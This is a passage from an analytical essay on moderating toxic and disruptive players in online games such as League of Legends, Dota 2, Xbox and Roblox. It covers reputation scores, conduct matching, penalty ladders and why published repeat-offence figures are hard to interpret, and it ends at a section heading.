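The same secrecy leaves honest players with odd styles unsure what will be punished, and it makes the system's decisions look arbitrary. In early November 2026, Thebausffs received a three-day suspension on all his Riot accounts after finishing a match 3/18/8 as a support. Kicevski (2026), in *Thebausffs' League of Legends Accounts Are All Temporarily Suspended*, reports that he had spent much of the match roaming and invading instead of playing with his lane partner, much as AdellaideSkyhart had. According to the notice, whose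 wording would cover almost any kind of bad match, player reports and an automated system had found that he had idled, given up early or acted in ways that hurt his team's chances.

Earlier the same week he had finished a match on another account with 2 kills, 22 deaths and 9 assists. One critic complained that he had not received even a 30-minute wait before his next match, and said the account was "whitelisted". The suspension makes a blanket exemption unlikely. Riot's software may instead give more weight to abandoning a lane than to dying. The second match may also have pushed a running total over the limit, or drawn more reports from teammates. Neither he nor his critics can tell which explanation is right, so he cannot know what to change.

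### The vote to end a ruined match

A ban after the match does nothing for the teammates who had to finish it. Since patch 26.10, in May 2026, Riot's software has also looked for severe disruption while a match is still going on. Once it confirms that somebody is irredeemably ruining the team's chances, it invites that person's teammates to vote on ending the match. The offender cannot vote, and neither can friends who joined the match together with the offender. Haas and Earnest set out what happens next:

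| | Vote passes | Vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| The match | Ends at once | Continues |
| Disrupted team | Loses no league points or matchmaking rating (the number that determines a player's opponents) | Cannot lose league points, and still gains them by winning |
| Opposing team | Gains league points as for a normal win | The patch notes announce no change |
| Offender | Receives a ban | The patch notes do not specify a penalty |

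Sabotage has to be detected before a team can vote to cancel a defeat, because a losing team would otherwise have a strong reason to invent a saboteur. Suppose a team gains 20 points for a win, loses 20 for a defeat, and has a 10% chance of recovering. Each member would lose 16 points on average by playing on, and none by voting to cancel the defeat. Four players could escape almost any bad match by accusing the fifth. Under Riot's rule, players cannot decide that a match qualifies for the vote.

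Once the software has confirmed the offence, the team won't lose points whether it votes to stop or play on. In the same example, playing on is now worth 2 points on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the team has to weigh a small chance of winning against the extra time. Riot kept the option to play on for teams that are close to victory, giving the example of a team about to destroy the enemy Nexus when one member sells all their items and runs in circles in the base.

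The software has less evidence in the middle of a match than at the end, and a mistake would make an innocent player lose the match as well as receive a ban. Haas and Earnest therefore write that the standard for acting mid-match is high and that most penalties will still come after the match. As a result, the vote helps against blatant sabotage but does little about a teammate who quietly avoids every fight.

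### Preferring to miss the guilty

Many players complain about quiet sabotage. In its later 2025 post, Riot anticipated the objection that players met such people in their games all the time and that Riot would never ban them all, and called this "a reasonable take". Marchoude reports that Leung-Harrison, who had already admitted that the detector missed some cases, wrote that avoiding false positives was very important because anyone can have a bad game. Riot planned to add detections over time and to make punishments harsher after a phase devoted to eliminating mistakes.

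The best argument for this preference is that the software gets another chance to catch a persistent saboteur each time they ruin a match. If it recognises a saboteur in only 20% of ruined matches, it still has about an 89% chance of catching someone who ruins ten. The argument fails for methods of sabotage that the software cannot recognise at all, because the people who use them can go on indefinitely. Repeated chances also do little against people who sabotage a single match in a bad temper. These people could account for much of the problem if sabotage resembles abusive chat, where Lin found that usually well-behaved players produced most of the abuse.

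Waiting also harms other players, which a ban count doesn't show. Those ten ruined matches each waste about half an hour for nine other people, or about 45 hours in all. But a mistaken ban can keep an innocent player out of the game for days, and that player may never return.

Innocent players with unusual styles are also more likely to be flagged the more matches they play. If the software has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging such a player in any one match, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a hundred matches is about 63%. Before his suspension in November 2026, Thebausffs had received a week's ban for dying 17 times as a support. Riot lifted that ban after an hour, though many fans thought he had deserved it, according to Mein-MMO's *Pro player banned in League of Legends, fans say*.

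## Reputation scores and matching players by conduct

A player who avoids every fight may never do enough in a single match to earn a ban. A reputation score lets the operator act on the pattern across matches. It combines weeks or months of reports, penalties and praise into a number or tier, which affects who the player is matched with, which kinds of chat they can use and what rewards they get. Mistaken reports also count toward the score, so it matters how fast the score recovers and whether the player can see it.

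### Xbox

Microsoft rated Xbox One players as "Good Player" (green), "Needs Improvement" (yellow) or "Avoid Me" (red). Xbox Wire compared the score to a driving record, which improves with every hour on the road without an accident. Complaints from a dozen people who had never played with someone together counted for less than one complaint from a person who had spent 15 minutes in a game with that player. The algorithm also considered the reporter's own reputation and how often they filed reports.

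Warnings began in March 2014, and red players who ignored them had a smaller choice of matches and could lose privileges such as broadcasting on Twitch (Xbox, 2014). Xbox (2016) later disclosed rough thresholds. Players typically reached the yellow tier, which put a warning bar on their profiles, after more than a dozen reports from different people or several dozen mutes. Continued reports brought a final warning, and a few more after that led to the red tier. Depending on the game, red players could be matched only with one another or started every match with their microphones muted. Scores recovered as players went without complaints, typically over a few months.

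Microsoft also stopped counting blocks, because competitive players were blocking people just to avoid meeting them again, and some were using blocks to manipulate the system. Staff could undo reports they judged inaccurate.

Xbox's documentation for game developers, last updated in August 2026, still requires games to keep players with a bad reputation apart from the rest, though a game may let other players opt in to meeting them. A group is given the reputation of its lowest-rated member. Games can file complaints themselves, for instance one per round against anyone who kills three or more teammates. The score also includes a bonus for followers, which rewards popularity regardless of conduct.

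### Dota 2

In Valve's Dota 2, players' privileges depend on their conduct scores. Until August 2023, the game had a single behaviour score, with a maximum of 10,000, that mainly influenced matchmaking. Valve then added a separate communication score for text and speech and raised both maximums to 12,000. Hawk Live's *New Player Behavior System and Reports in Dota 2* lists what a player loses at each level.

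| Score falls below | Behaviour score | Communication score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Coaching | Coaching; pings on allies' abilities |
| 8,000 | – | Voice chat |
| 7,000 | Item drops after matches | Tipping other players |
| 6,000 | – | Text chat |
| 5,000 | Pausing the match | – |
| 3,000 | Ranked play | Free use of preset phrases and pings, which now share a 30-second delay |

The same update removed the limit on how many reports a player could file, and the new formula soon went wrong. Quinn Callahan, a professional player with a history of abusive behaviour, played 15 matches on his stream without communicating and lost 800 points, according to WIN.gg's *Quinn proves behavior score is broken, and Valve responds*. At that rate, a player with a perfect score would lose access to ranked play after about 170 matches. Callahan blamed his fame and his past conduct, and said top players report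 one another much more freely than others do. On 7 September Valve changed the formula, and he gained more than 4,000 points, according to Dot Esports' *Quinn vindicated*. Other players' scores rose too, which suggests the formula had been too harsh in general.

The loss of privileges had a side effect that Valve had to fix at once. Players with low scores could not pause a match or resume a paused one, and esports.gg (2023) reports that this trapped players in a match for over an hour.

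### Counter-Strike and League of Legends

Counter-Strike's Trust Factor affects only matchmaking, and Valve hides the score from players. An earlier system favoured players who linked a phone number and reached a certain rank, which separated people who would have been happy to play together. Steam's *Trust Factor Matchmaking* (2017) gives some of the inputs that replaced those conditions, including time spent in the game, time spent in other games on Steam and how often others had reported the player for cheating. Valve now declines to publish a list because, according to Steam Support's *CS2*, it does not want players to worry about any particular action. It confirms only that phone numbers and rank still count, and advises anyone who wants a better score to keep playing legitimately.

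When players queue together, Valve uses the lowest score in the group. It warns members with Prime status, the verified tier, if a friend's score will affect their match "slightly" or "significantly". A player can therefore learn from a friend that their own score is low, but not why.

League of Legends' Honor levels used to rise with the number of matches a player completed without a penalty. In February 2025, Riot rebuilt Honor to move up and down with recent conduct (Cabreros, 2025, *Patch 25.04 Notes*). New players start at the neutral level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are for consistently positive players, who earn more rewards, and level 5 also unlocks a ping that calls on a particular ally. Players at levels 1 and 2 have an active penalty and have lost some access to chat and rewards. Riot warns players before their level drops and shows them how many matches they must play to lift a penalty.

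Much of the praise behind Honor comes from votes, which players can give to both teammates and opponents. According to Nerfplz (2026), a player's guide, communicating usefully raises a player's level faster than staying silent. Cabreros does not list better teammates among Honor's effects. However, according to Richman (2020), in *Riot is building a "good behavior island" to deal with toxicity*, Riot applied for a patent on giving its most honourable players better matchmaking.

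| System | What players see | How a score recovers | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Their tier and a six-month history, with the kinds of complaint | By playing without complaints, typically for a few months | Exact weights |
| Dota 2 | Two numbers, with published thresholds | Through later matches, at no stated speed | The cost of each report |
| Trust Factor | Only warnings about friends with lower scores | By continuing to play, at no stated speed | The score and most inputs |
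| Honor | A level from 1 to 5 and the matches left on a penalty | After a set number of matches for penalties, otherwise with recent conduct | How Riot weighs votes and conduct |

Riot kept the timing of its rewards unpredictable because players who knew the schedule would behave well only when it counted, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *LoL*. It hides its criteria for sabotage for much the same reason. But Callahan could show that Dota 2's formula was faulty only because he could watch the score fall. A Counter-Strike player with the same problem, unable to see a score, would have noticed only bad matches. Xbox shows players their history but hides the weights, which seems the better compromise because players can spot an error without learning how much each offence lowers their score.

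### The argument over prisoner's islands

Riot Games' *Banished to Prisoner's Island* (2017) uses the term "prisoner's island" for any design that separates players who break the rules and matches them only with one another. If 2% of players were abusive and the software assembled teams at random, about 17% of an ordinary player's ten-player matches would include at least one abuser. Perfect separation would reduce that to zero without the operator having to ban anyone.

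Riot gave two reasons for refusing. It said that most bad behaviour comes from a misstep rather than a commitment to ruining games, and that people do not learn better conduct in worse company. It also said that the island would be miserable even without abuse, because a small pool of players makes for long waits and lopsided matches. If one player in a hundred were on the island and the software kept its usual standard for matching skill, a one-minute wait would become about 100 minutes. The software could shorten the wait only by accepting more uneven teams.

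Jeffrey Lin had made a similar case two years earlier under his screen name, Lyte. In *Player Behavior Design Values*, Lyte (2015) called the island "lazy design" and wrote that exposure to bad behaviour made players up to 320% more likely to quit. That figure is a reason to avoid both concentrating abuse on offenders and leaving them among everyone else.

A stronger objection to matching abusive players only with each other is Lin's older finding that consistently abusive players produce only about 5% of abusive chat. Removing much of the rest would require isolating many players who usually behave well.

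Lin accepted one kind of separate queue, League's low-priority queue for leavers. He argued that it works because players know exactly what put them there and how to get out. Riot barred players who were abusive in chat from ranked matches until they improved, which sent them into unranked matches with limits on how much they could type. Lin denied that this isolated offenders with one another, because most of the people they met there behaved well and would pressure them to do the same.

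Dota 2 has a harsher system. According to Steam Support's *Dota*, players who abandon matches or attract enough reports go to a low-priority pool, where they can play only one mode and earn no item drops. To leave, they must win up to five matches, so sitting idle does not help. Someone who wins half the time would need ten matches on average to win five. Anyone who queues with them joins the pool too, and support staff never shorten the penalty.

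### How a low score can sustain itself

Conduct matching gives players with low conduct scores worse-behaved teammates. If this leads to more offences or reports, the score partly causes what it measures.

There is good evidence that abuse spreads within a team. *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2024) analysed two months of voice chat flags from Call of Duty: Warzone. Teammates may swear at the same event or set each other off, so a simple correlation would exaggerate the influence of one on the other. The study therefore used how often each teammate had been abusive in matches with other people to predict abuse in the current match. Having only abusive teammates raised a player's own chance of abusive speech by 2.91 to 7.57 percentage points, or 26 to 30 times the average rate. The method cannot rule out that habitual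 abusers also provoke people by playing badly, but players matched with them would experience that effect too.

The effect is modest in absolute terms. The lowest estimate is for pairs matched by the software, whose average rate was 0.102%. If half of a player's partners were abusive, the player's own rate would rise to about 1.6%, or one match in 64, so most players with abusive partners would still seldom be flagged.

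The researchers' model assumes that an abusive partner influences everyone equally, so rearranging the pairs changes who hears the abuse but not the total. Separating offenders from other people would raise the total only if offenders were easier to provoke, and lower it if they were harder to provoke. Riot's argument about reform depends on how easily offenders are provoked compared with other people, and Lin offered no figures on this.

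Qian, Angst and Son (2025), in *GG or Rage Quit?*, followed 1,358 Dota 2 players and found that abuse from teammates carried over into a player's later matches, even after a break. This is weaker evidence for contagion because Dota 2 tends to match badly behaved players with each other, so players with abusive teammates would be more abusive than average even if teammates had no influence on each other.

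An example with invented numbers shows how the loop could work. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100. A match without a report adds 1 point, and a match with a report costs 5. The chance of a hostile teammate is 30% at 70 points, 40% at 60 points, and so on. Players get reported in 10% of peaceful matches and in 30% of matches with a hostile teammate, because they lose their tempers more and angry people report more freely. Players A and B have the same temperament and start with 70 points each, but B then receives two undeserved reports.

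| Matches played since | A's score | B's score | A's expected reports in the next 20 matches | B's expected reports in the next 20 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 80 | 74.5 | 50.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 120 | 78.8 | 42.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

B now looks like a much worse player than A, and B's extra reports are real. Under these rules, scores above about 67 tend to rise and scores below that tend to fall. If both players met hostile teammates in 30% of matches regardless of their scores, both would gain 0.8 points every 20 matches and B would stay ten points behind.

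Faster recovery weakens the loop. If a match without a report added 2 points, the tipping point would drop from 67 to about 7, and B's score would rise. The score of a genuine offender reported in a quarter of all matches would also rise, whereas it would fall under the slower rule. An operator that wants to free players like B must accept freeing some offenders too.

Low-priority players in Dota 2 who receive further reports must play more low-priority matches, and those at the maximum of five are also banned from matchmaking. The players reporting them are in the same pool because they quit, sabotaged or abused others, or queued with someone who had. Xbox considers the reporter's reputation, which could weaken this cycle of reports and penalties, since reports from red players might count for less. But it would also give less protection to a red player whom another red player really is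 abusing.

### What conduct matching achieved

Valve has made the most direct claim of success, saying that most players in its 2017 experiment generated fewer reports in matches that used Trust Factor. It gave no numbers, and reports could have fallen for most players while rising for the few with the lowest scores. Better detection of cheating, which was one of Trust Factor's inputs, could also explain the drop by itself.

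After its ranked restrictions moved offenders into unranked matches, Riot reported that the share of ranked matches with extreme abuse had fallen by 47%, to 0.8%, which implies about 1.5% before. The share with moderate abuse fell from an eighth to a tenth. These are large improvements for ranked players, but some of the abuse probably moved to unranked matches with the offenders. A figure for both kinds of match together would show how much abuse disappeared.

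Ordinary players benefit from having fewer abusive strangers on their team. In *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*, Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025) found that one abusive stranger on a player's team in Modern Warfare III delayed that player's next match by about 18 hours after a loss and 23 after a win, five to seven times the usual gap. Abuse from friends in the same group had no significant effect. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to match strangers by conduct, even if the total amount of abuse stays the same.

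Matching everyone by conduct went badly in Dota 2. For several months in 2017, Valve gave the behaviour score so much weight that polite, experienced players kept meeting beginners. PCGamesN reports that some of them deliberately lowered their scores to get teammates of similar skill. In October, Valve's *Product Update* (2017) announced that behaviour would now mainly affect matchmaking for a very small percentage of the worst offenders. Because the pool of players is limited, matching more strictly by conduct means matching less strictly by skill, and vice versa.

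Even the narrower version did not contain the worst players well enough for Valve. In September 2019 it began banning players with exceptionally low scores, calling them "too big of a tax" on everyone else. GosuGamers' *Matchmaking bans, changes, and status* reproduces Valve's post.

No one has measured whether low tiers trap people. Microsoft's estimate of a few months is for a typical player, who may never have been restricted to matches with other red players. In WIN.gg's *Is Dota 2 really better with a high behavior score?*, the writer fell to a very low score through regular arguments and found that climbing back took frequent commendations from other players. Valve could test for a trap by comparing players just above and just below a threshold, such as the 3,000 points needed for ranked play. The two groups would have behaved almost identically beforehand, so a gap that widened afterwards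 would come mostly from the restriction.

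## Penalties and what repeat-offence figures show

Players lose privileges when a pattern of conduct lowers their reputation score. For a particular offence, most operators impose a penalty from a ladder that starts with a warning and ends with a permanent ban. They defend the mild first steps with figures showing that most punished players never need a second penalty. Riot said in 2025 that under 10% do. Penalties that changed nobody's behaviour could produce the same figure, so it doesn't prove that light penalties work.

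### The ladder

Riot Games lists six kinds of penalty for all its games: warnings, delays before the next match, restrictions on a feature such as chat, temporary suspensions, permanent account suspensions, and hardware bans, which block the player's device. In the shooter Valorant, chat and ranked restrictions last 3 to 14 days, and bans from the game last from a week to forever, according to Riot's *Voice and Chat Restrictions*. Penalties for small offences usually start light, but Riot has no "three strikes" rule and can permanently suspend an account for one serious offence.

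Since August 2023, Xbox has given players strikes for violations, a system that Xbox (2023) compares to penalty points on a driving licence. A player with two strikes is suspended for a day and a player with four for seven days. A player with eight loses access to messaging, party chat and multiplayer games for a year. Each strike expires after six months. Suspended players can still play alone and use what they have bought, except after the most serious violations.

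Roblox's penalty steps are much shorter. Players who keep typing messages that the filter blocks get a warning, then a mute that lengthens with each further violation, according to Roblox's *Why am I getting warnings in chat?* Repeated minor chat offences used to bring a time-out of at most half an hour. In February, Roblox (2026) extended the range to between five minutes and several days.

Riot also tries to choose penalties that affect what the offender cares about. In Lyte's 2014 post on reform, the Riot designer Socrates explained that highly competitive players used to ignore any number of warnings until they lost their accounts. Ranked restrictions instead kept them out of ranked matches, which they cared about most, until they had won a set number of other matches. In Lyte's 2015 post on punishment, another designer, Drevarius, argued that limiting how many messages players can send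 to their team makes them choose between insulting a teammate and coordinating an attack, and that most choose to coordinate because they want to win. That year, players could also keep their end-of-season ranked rewards if they had worked off any chat or ranked restriction by the cutoff. Players who had received a ban of 7 to 14 days at any time in the season could not, according to SiliconANGLE's *League of Legends will still offer ranked rewards to reformed toxic players* (2015).

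### Why operators start low

In a May 2025 post that Twogpedia reprints, Leung-Harrison cited behavioural economics research on crime, which he said suggests that proportionate, swift and clear punishments work better than severe ones. Many players want a 14-day ban for a first "soft int", meaning sabotage mild enough to pass for bad play. He answered that harsher penalties had not meaningfully changed the rate of offences in League, and that it seemed to matter most that the notice came soon after the offence and showed that Riot had identified it accurately.

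Evidence from outside games partly supports this theory. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reviews it as background to experiments on Roblox. Reviews of criminology find that harsher punishment does not appear to deter crime, and studies of longer prison sentences disagree about repeat offending. More severe school suspensions did not improve pupils' later behaviour either. But drivers who lost their licences for 91 to 180 days offended at a lower rate than those who lost them for 30 days or less. In a 1972 study of children, time-outs of 15 or 30 minutes reduced bad behaviour by 35%, while one-minute time-outs were followed by a 12% increase. A penalty can therefore be too light to work, and the theory does not specify where that threshold lies.

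### Explaining the ban

Riot's best-known evidence concerns what it told players about their bans. Banned players were often unsure what they had done wrong and kept behaving badly when they returned. Riot then began sending them reform cards and later automated the process. Scientific American reported the results.

| What the punished player received | Share who reformed |
|---|---|
| A notice naming only the kind of offence | 50% |
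| A reform card with the Tribunal's judgement and the chat and actions that led to the ban, up to a month after the offence | 70% |
| Automated feedback within 5 to 10 minutes | 92% |

The 50% covers the three months after the penalty, and the article gives no separate follow-up period for the other two figures.

Riot probably did not run the three conditions side by side, so these results may not cleanly separate the effect of explanation from that of speed. Cummings (2013), in *GDC*, summarises a talk in which Lin described the reform cards as an experiment. In that account, Riot sent the cards to all banned players, so the only comparison was with people it had banned earlier. Riot's own explanation of the 70% also varied. Lyte's 2014 post attributed it to meaningful feedback with a short delay, whereas Scientific American attributed it to cards that could take weeks to arrive.

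The automated system also punished different people than the Tribunal did. Players reached the Tribunal only after hundreds of reports, so most had behaved badly for a long time. The automated system could punish someone for a single match, and people who lose their temper once are less likely to reoffend, whatever notice they get. According to Riot Games, the system issued only two-week and permanent bans in its first test. A permanently banned account cannot reoffend, and Riot has not said whether it counted these accounts as reformed.

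Riot also said that combining chat restrictions with bans reformed 40% more players than bans alone. This was another comparison between an old system and a new one. Riot had credited reform cards with raising the reform rate from 50% to 70%, which is also a 40% increase, so both claims may describe the same improvement.

Explaining a penalty probably helps, since players cannot stop doing something if they don't know what it was. Cummings reports that some punished players wrote to Riot to apologise and ask how to avoid further offences. When others complained on the forum, the community generally agreed with the punishment. These reactions show that some players understood their penalties, but not how many changed their behaviour as a result.

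### The published figures

The table converts every published figure into the share of punished players who offended again. Many sources gave the share who did not, a more favourable-sounding number. The 2011 figure comes from Engadget's *Over one percent of League of Legends players have been banned* (2011). The definition of a repeat comes from Riot's announcement, which said reformed players never entered the Tribunal again. The 2015 figure comes from a post by Lin, quoted in MCV's *Incidences of homophobia, sexism and racism in League of Legends*. The strike system results come from Xbox (2024), and the voice penalty results come from Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024).

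| Date | Game or service | Offended again | What counts as a repeat | Follow-up | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | League of Legends | About 50% | Returning to the Tribunal | Up to seven months | Riot, in Engadget |
| 2015 | League of Legends | 8.4% | Another offence after one reported penalty | Not stated | Riot, in MCV |
| Reported 2016 | League of Legends | 50%, 30% or 8%, depending on the notice | Conduct warranting another punishment | Three months for the first figure | Riot, in Scientific American |
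| 2021 | All Riot games | Under 10% | Another penalty | The rest of the calendar year | Riot Games |
| 2022 | Xbox | About 33% | A second suspension | Apparently the calendar year | Xbox |
| 2023–24 | Xbox, after any strike | 12% | Another enforcement | Up to nine months | Xbox |
| 2023–24 | Xbox, after a strike for reported voice chat | 2% | Another enforcement | Not stated | Xbox |
| July 2024 | Call of Duty, voice chat | 20% | Another offence after a voice penalty | Unclear | Call of Duty |
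| July–August 2024 | Roblox, second violation in a month | 60–63% | Any detected violation, on any account linked to the person | 21 days | Roblox staff, in Gleason and colleagues |
| July–August 2024 | Roblox, first violation in a month | 37–39% | The same | 21 days | Roblox staff, in Gleason and colleagues |
| 2025 | League of Legends | Under 10% | Not defined | Not stated | Riot, in Twogpedia |

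These figures all come from operators and are not comparable with one another. Roblox's highest rate is more than six times Riot's, even though Roblox followed players for only three weeks. This does not show that Riot's players reform six times as well, because Roblox counted any violation of its rules and followed people across all the accounts it could link to them.

Repeat-offence figures can depend heavily on the length of the follow-up period. Riot's 2021 figure counts second penalties within the calendar year, so a player punished in December had less than a month in which to reoffend. If first penalties were spread evenly over the year and players were equally likely to earn another in any month, a 10% rate by 31 December would mean about 19% within twelve months of the first penalty. Xbox's 12% has the same weakness because it includes people who received their first strike shortly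 before the count, which makes the apparent improvement from 33% in 2022 hard to interpret. Xbox had also shortened many suspensions under the new system, and it took the 88% who did not reoffend as evidence that most players improve after one suspension, even a short one. The figure is compatible with that, but also with players improving without any suspension.

Call of Duty's operator reported 67% fewer repeat voice offenders in two of its games after it improved enforcement in June 2024. Its earlier figure, in GamesBeat's *How ToxMod's AI impacted toxicity in Call of Duty voice chat*, was a fall of 8% from one month to the next. At that rate a 67% drop would take about 13 months, but this one took at most four, so the new enforcement probably had some effect. However, the drop could include offenders the operator had removed and players who had left Modern Warfare III, which was almost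 a year old when the figure was reported.

A small group of repeat offenders can still cause much of the harm. Modulate found that about half of the infractions in Call of Duty's first trial of voice moderation came from first-time offenders and the rest from repeat offenders. If a fifth of offenders reoffended, as the July 2024 figure implies, they would have to average about five more offences each to account for the repeat offences.

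### What detection hides

An operator can count only the repeat offences it detects. Let *r* be the share of punished players who really offend again, *n* the number of further offences each of them commits, and *d* the chance that the operator catches any one offence. The chance that a player gets away with all *n* offences is (1−*d*)^*n*, so the observed rate of repeat offending is

observed rate = *r* × [1 − (1−*d*)^*n*]

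Suppose half of punished players offend again, three times each, and the operator catches one offence in ten. The chance of escaping three times is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the operator catches 27% of those who reoffend. The observed repeat-offence rate is half of that, about 14%. The operator could then report that 86% of punished players reformed, when only 50% did. If it caught half of all offences, the observed rate would be 44%, much closer to the true 50%.

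An observed reoffence rate under 10% is weak evidence that few players reoffend unless the operator also publishes its detection rate. If each reoffender commits three further offences and the operator detects 10% of offences, an observed rate of 10% means that about 37% of players reoffended. If each reoffender commits only one further offence, the same observed rate could mean that every player reoffended.

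The detection rate is probably high for slurs in text chat and low for sabotage, much of which Riot's old detector seems to have missed. Leung-Harrison quoted his figure of under 10% in May 2025, just as Riot was introducing its new sabotage detector, so much of the data behind the figure probably came from the old one. Better detection should raise the observed repeat-offence rate even if players behave no worse, so an operator that judges its penalties by this rate would see them appear to fail.

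The formula assumes that every offence is equally likely to be detected. But some players learn what the software misses and offend repeatedly without appearing in the figures. Players who return on another account also drop out of the figures unless the operator links the accounts.

### Catching people at their worst

Operators punish players just after they have behaved badly, often unusually badly. Most of these players would behave better over the next few weeks even without a penalty. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A student who gets an exceptionally low mark usually does better on the next test for the same reason, with or without extra lessons.

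Riot's own figures suggest the effect should be large. Leung-Harrison says that 95% of disruptive incidents come from players who usually behave well. In its 2022 update, Riot instead gave 95% as the share of disruptive *people* who are only sometimes disruptive, and in 2015 Lin attributed 87% of abuse to neutral and positive players. Under any of these figures, most of the people Riot punishes would probably have behaved well in their next match anyway.

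Suppose that penalties have no effect. Ordinary players receive 95% of the penalties and lash out in 1% of their matches, while habitual offenders receive the other 5% and lash out in 30% of theirs. If everyone plays 50 more matches and the operator catches one offence in ten, it would catch about 5% of the ordinary players again and 78% of the habitual offenders, or about 8.5% overall. But just over 42% of all the punished players would have lashed out at least once more. Riot could therefore truthfully report a rate under 10% even if its penalties had changed nothing.

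The numbers are invented, apart from the 95%, and the 1% is Leung-Harrison's own illustration. They show that Riot's published rate would be much the same whether or not its penalties worked, so they are not evidence that the penalties fail.

Players who quit also lower the reported repeat-offence rate. If 100 players receive a penalty, 30 of them quit and the operator catches 10 of the other 70 again, it can report that 90% did not reoffend, even though it caught one in seven of those who kept playing.

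Penalties can also suppress offences for as long as they last. Riot Games (2023) announced that players punished for severe chat abuse, feeding or repeated absences would have to play in other modes before returning to ranked, and acknowledged that ranked matches produce considerably more disruption. A player who spends several weeks in calmer matches faces fewer provocations, and may lose their temper again on returning to ranked. Lin wrote that Riot was watching how players behaved after the first ranked restrictions and saw "pretty positive signs", but gave no figures.

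Players raised several of these objections at the time. After Riot reported an 18% fall in verbal harassment reports in ranked games, one critic suggested that the season had ended or that people were playing less before Christmas. Lyte replied that analysts correct for such changes by comparing with earlier years, and that Riot also measured abuse directly from chat logs. His reply answers the seasonal objection well but does not address regression to the mean. To do that, Riot would need a comparison group of similar offenders whom it treated differently. Lyte added that anyone who wanted the full experimental data would have to attend one of his university or conference talks.

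### What controlled tests support

Gleason and colleagues ran the most informative tests, in July and August 2024. Their first experiment randomly assigned 511,304 people with their first violation in a month to a suspension of an hour or a day. The second compared suspensions of one and three days among 262,745 people with a second violation in a month. Because assignment was random, regression to the mean affects both groups equally, and the difference between them must come from the length of the suspension. The researchers excluded children under 13 and extremely serious offences.

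The table gives the share who had reoffended by each point, counting from the start of the suspension.

| | First violation: 1 hour | First violation: 1 day | Gap (points) | Second violation: 1 day | Second violation: 3 days | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 20.5% | 18.6% | 1.9 | 38.2% | 33.5% | 4.7 |
| After 14 days | 30.8% | 29.0% | 1.8 | 53.9% | 50.1% | 3.8 |
| After 21 days | 38.6% | 37.4% | 1.2 | 63.0% | 60.1% | 2.9 |

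Longer suspensions did better at every point, and the researchers conclude that the benefit fades but lasts at least three weeks. It is less clear how much of the benefit is reform. People cannot offend while they are locked out, so the longer suspension gave its group a head start. The gap between the groups then narrowed. If the longer suspension had also made people behave better afterwards, the gap should have kept widening for a while, at least in the first experiment, where most people had not yet reoffended. The longer suspension seems mainly to have postponed offences, but the evidence is not conclusive, because each row includes only people whom the researchers could observe for that long, so the groups change slightly from row to row.

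While the longer suspension was still running and the shorter one had ended, reoffending was only 33% lower among players given the longer suspension in the first experiment, and 26% lower in the second. An effective suspension would have cut it to almost nothing. Gleason and colleagues infer that suspended players were using alternate accounts, which they could detect because they tracked each person's linked accounts together.

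Suspending players for a day instead of an hour cut reoffending from 12.8% to 11.2% among first-time offenders and from 41.5% to 39.7% among people with five or more earlier violations. That is 1.6 and 1.8 fewer reoffenders per hundred people. An operator that wants to prevent as many repeat offences as possible therefore gains about as much from longer suspensions for either group. The Roblox study reports that the longer suspension worked best on first-time offenders, based on relative reductions of 12.6% for them and 4.4% for the frequent offenders. Frequent offenders also played about as much as before, while first-time offenders spent 5% less time on Roblox.

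These experiments cannot show whether a suspension is better than no penalty, because everyone in them received one. The longest suspension was three days, so they also do not test Leung-Harrison's claim that a 14-day ban for a first offence would do little good.

Roblox's tests of milder measures found effects of a similar size. In experiments in 2025, warnings and time-outs in chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties arising from abuse reports by 6% (Roblox, 2026). Part of the drop in filtered messages may be due to muted players being unable to send any.

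In late 2012, Riot began a controlled experiment that tested advice instead of penalties. It showed players 24 tips in three colours and at different points in the game, 216 combinations in all, and compared them with a group that saw none. According to Scientific American, a warning that harassed teammates perform worse reduced verbal abuse by 6.2% and offensive language by 11%, but it had a strong effect only when it appeared in red. Riot published only a few of the results. If none of the tips had worked, about 11 of the 216 combinations would still have passed the usual 5% significance test by chance, so the best-looking results probably exaggerate the effect. Lin considered the improvements too small and short-lived to change the game's culture.

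The controlled tests found improvements of roughly 3% to 13%, far smaller than the rise from 50% to 92% that Riot reported after it began explaining penalties and then issuing them immediately. Explanation and speed may still work better than anything Roblox tested, but nobody has published a randomised test of either in a game. An operator could easily test explanation by sending half of its punished players the chat log and the other half a notice naming only the offence, both on the same day, and comparing how many reoffend on any linked account.

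### After a permanent ban

Recidivism figures are least informative about permanently banned players, who have no later record on the banned account. Leung-Harrison estimated that about 0.1% of players repeatedly commit egregious offences, and said that many of them keep escalating until Riot bans them permanently. Lighter penalties evidently fail to deter this group, and mainly serve to give Riot evidence before it imposes a permanent ban.

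Researchers have also paid little attention to how players experience the penalty. *Punishment and Its Discontents*, a peer-reviewed study of permanent bans in League of Legends, addresses that gap. It describes the ban as a platform's most severe punishment because it takes away both the account and everything the player has bought for it. The penalty is very unequal, because some players have spent years and hundreds of dollars on an account while others would lose almost nothing by abandoning a new one in a free game. The threat is therefore weakest against players who already treat their accounts as disposable.

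A long temporary ban can fail to persuade even a player who knows the reason for it. One commenter on Lyte's 2014 post described a match in which teammates blamed him for losing and repeatedly insulted him until he cursed back. He wrote that they all reported him, and that matches like this had led to his two-week ban. He may have left out some of what he said, and people who feel unfairly treated are the most likely to post. But he did not dispute that he had cursed. He objected that Riot had punished his reply and not the provocation. Sending him his chat log could not resolve that objection, because Riot removed other players' messages from the logs it sent.

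## Wrongful bans and the arithmetic of error

Riot claims that its new sabotage detector is 99.95% accurate, according to *Riot is quietly rewriting how League handles trolls* (Smith, 2026), an article on the gaming site FinalBoss. This figure doesn't settle how many of the bans in Riot's tenfold increase were deserved. Its origin is unclear, and it could mean that one ban in seven is wrong or that one in 2,000 is, depending on what it is a percentage of.

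### Where the figure comes from

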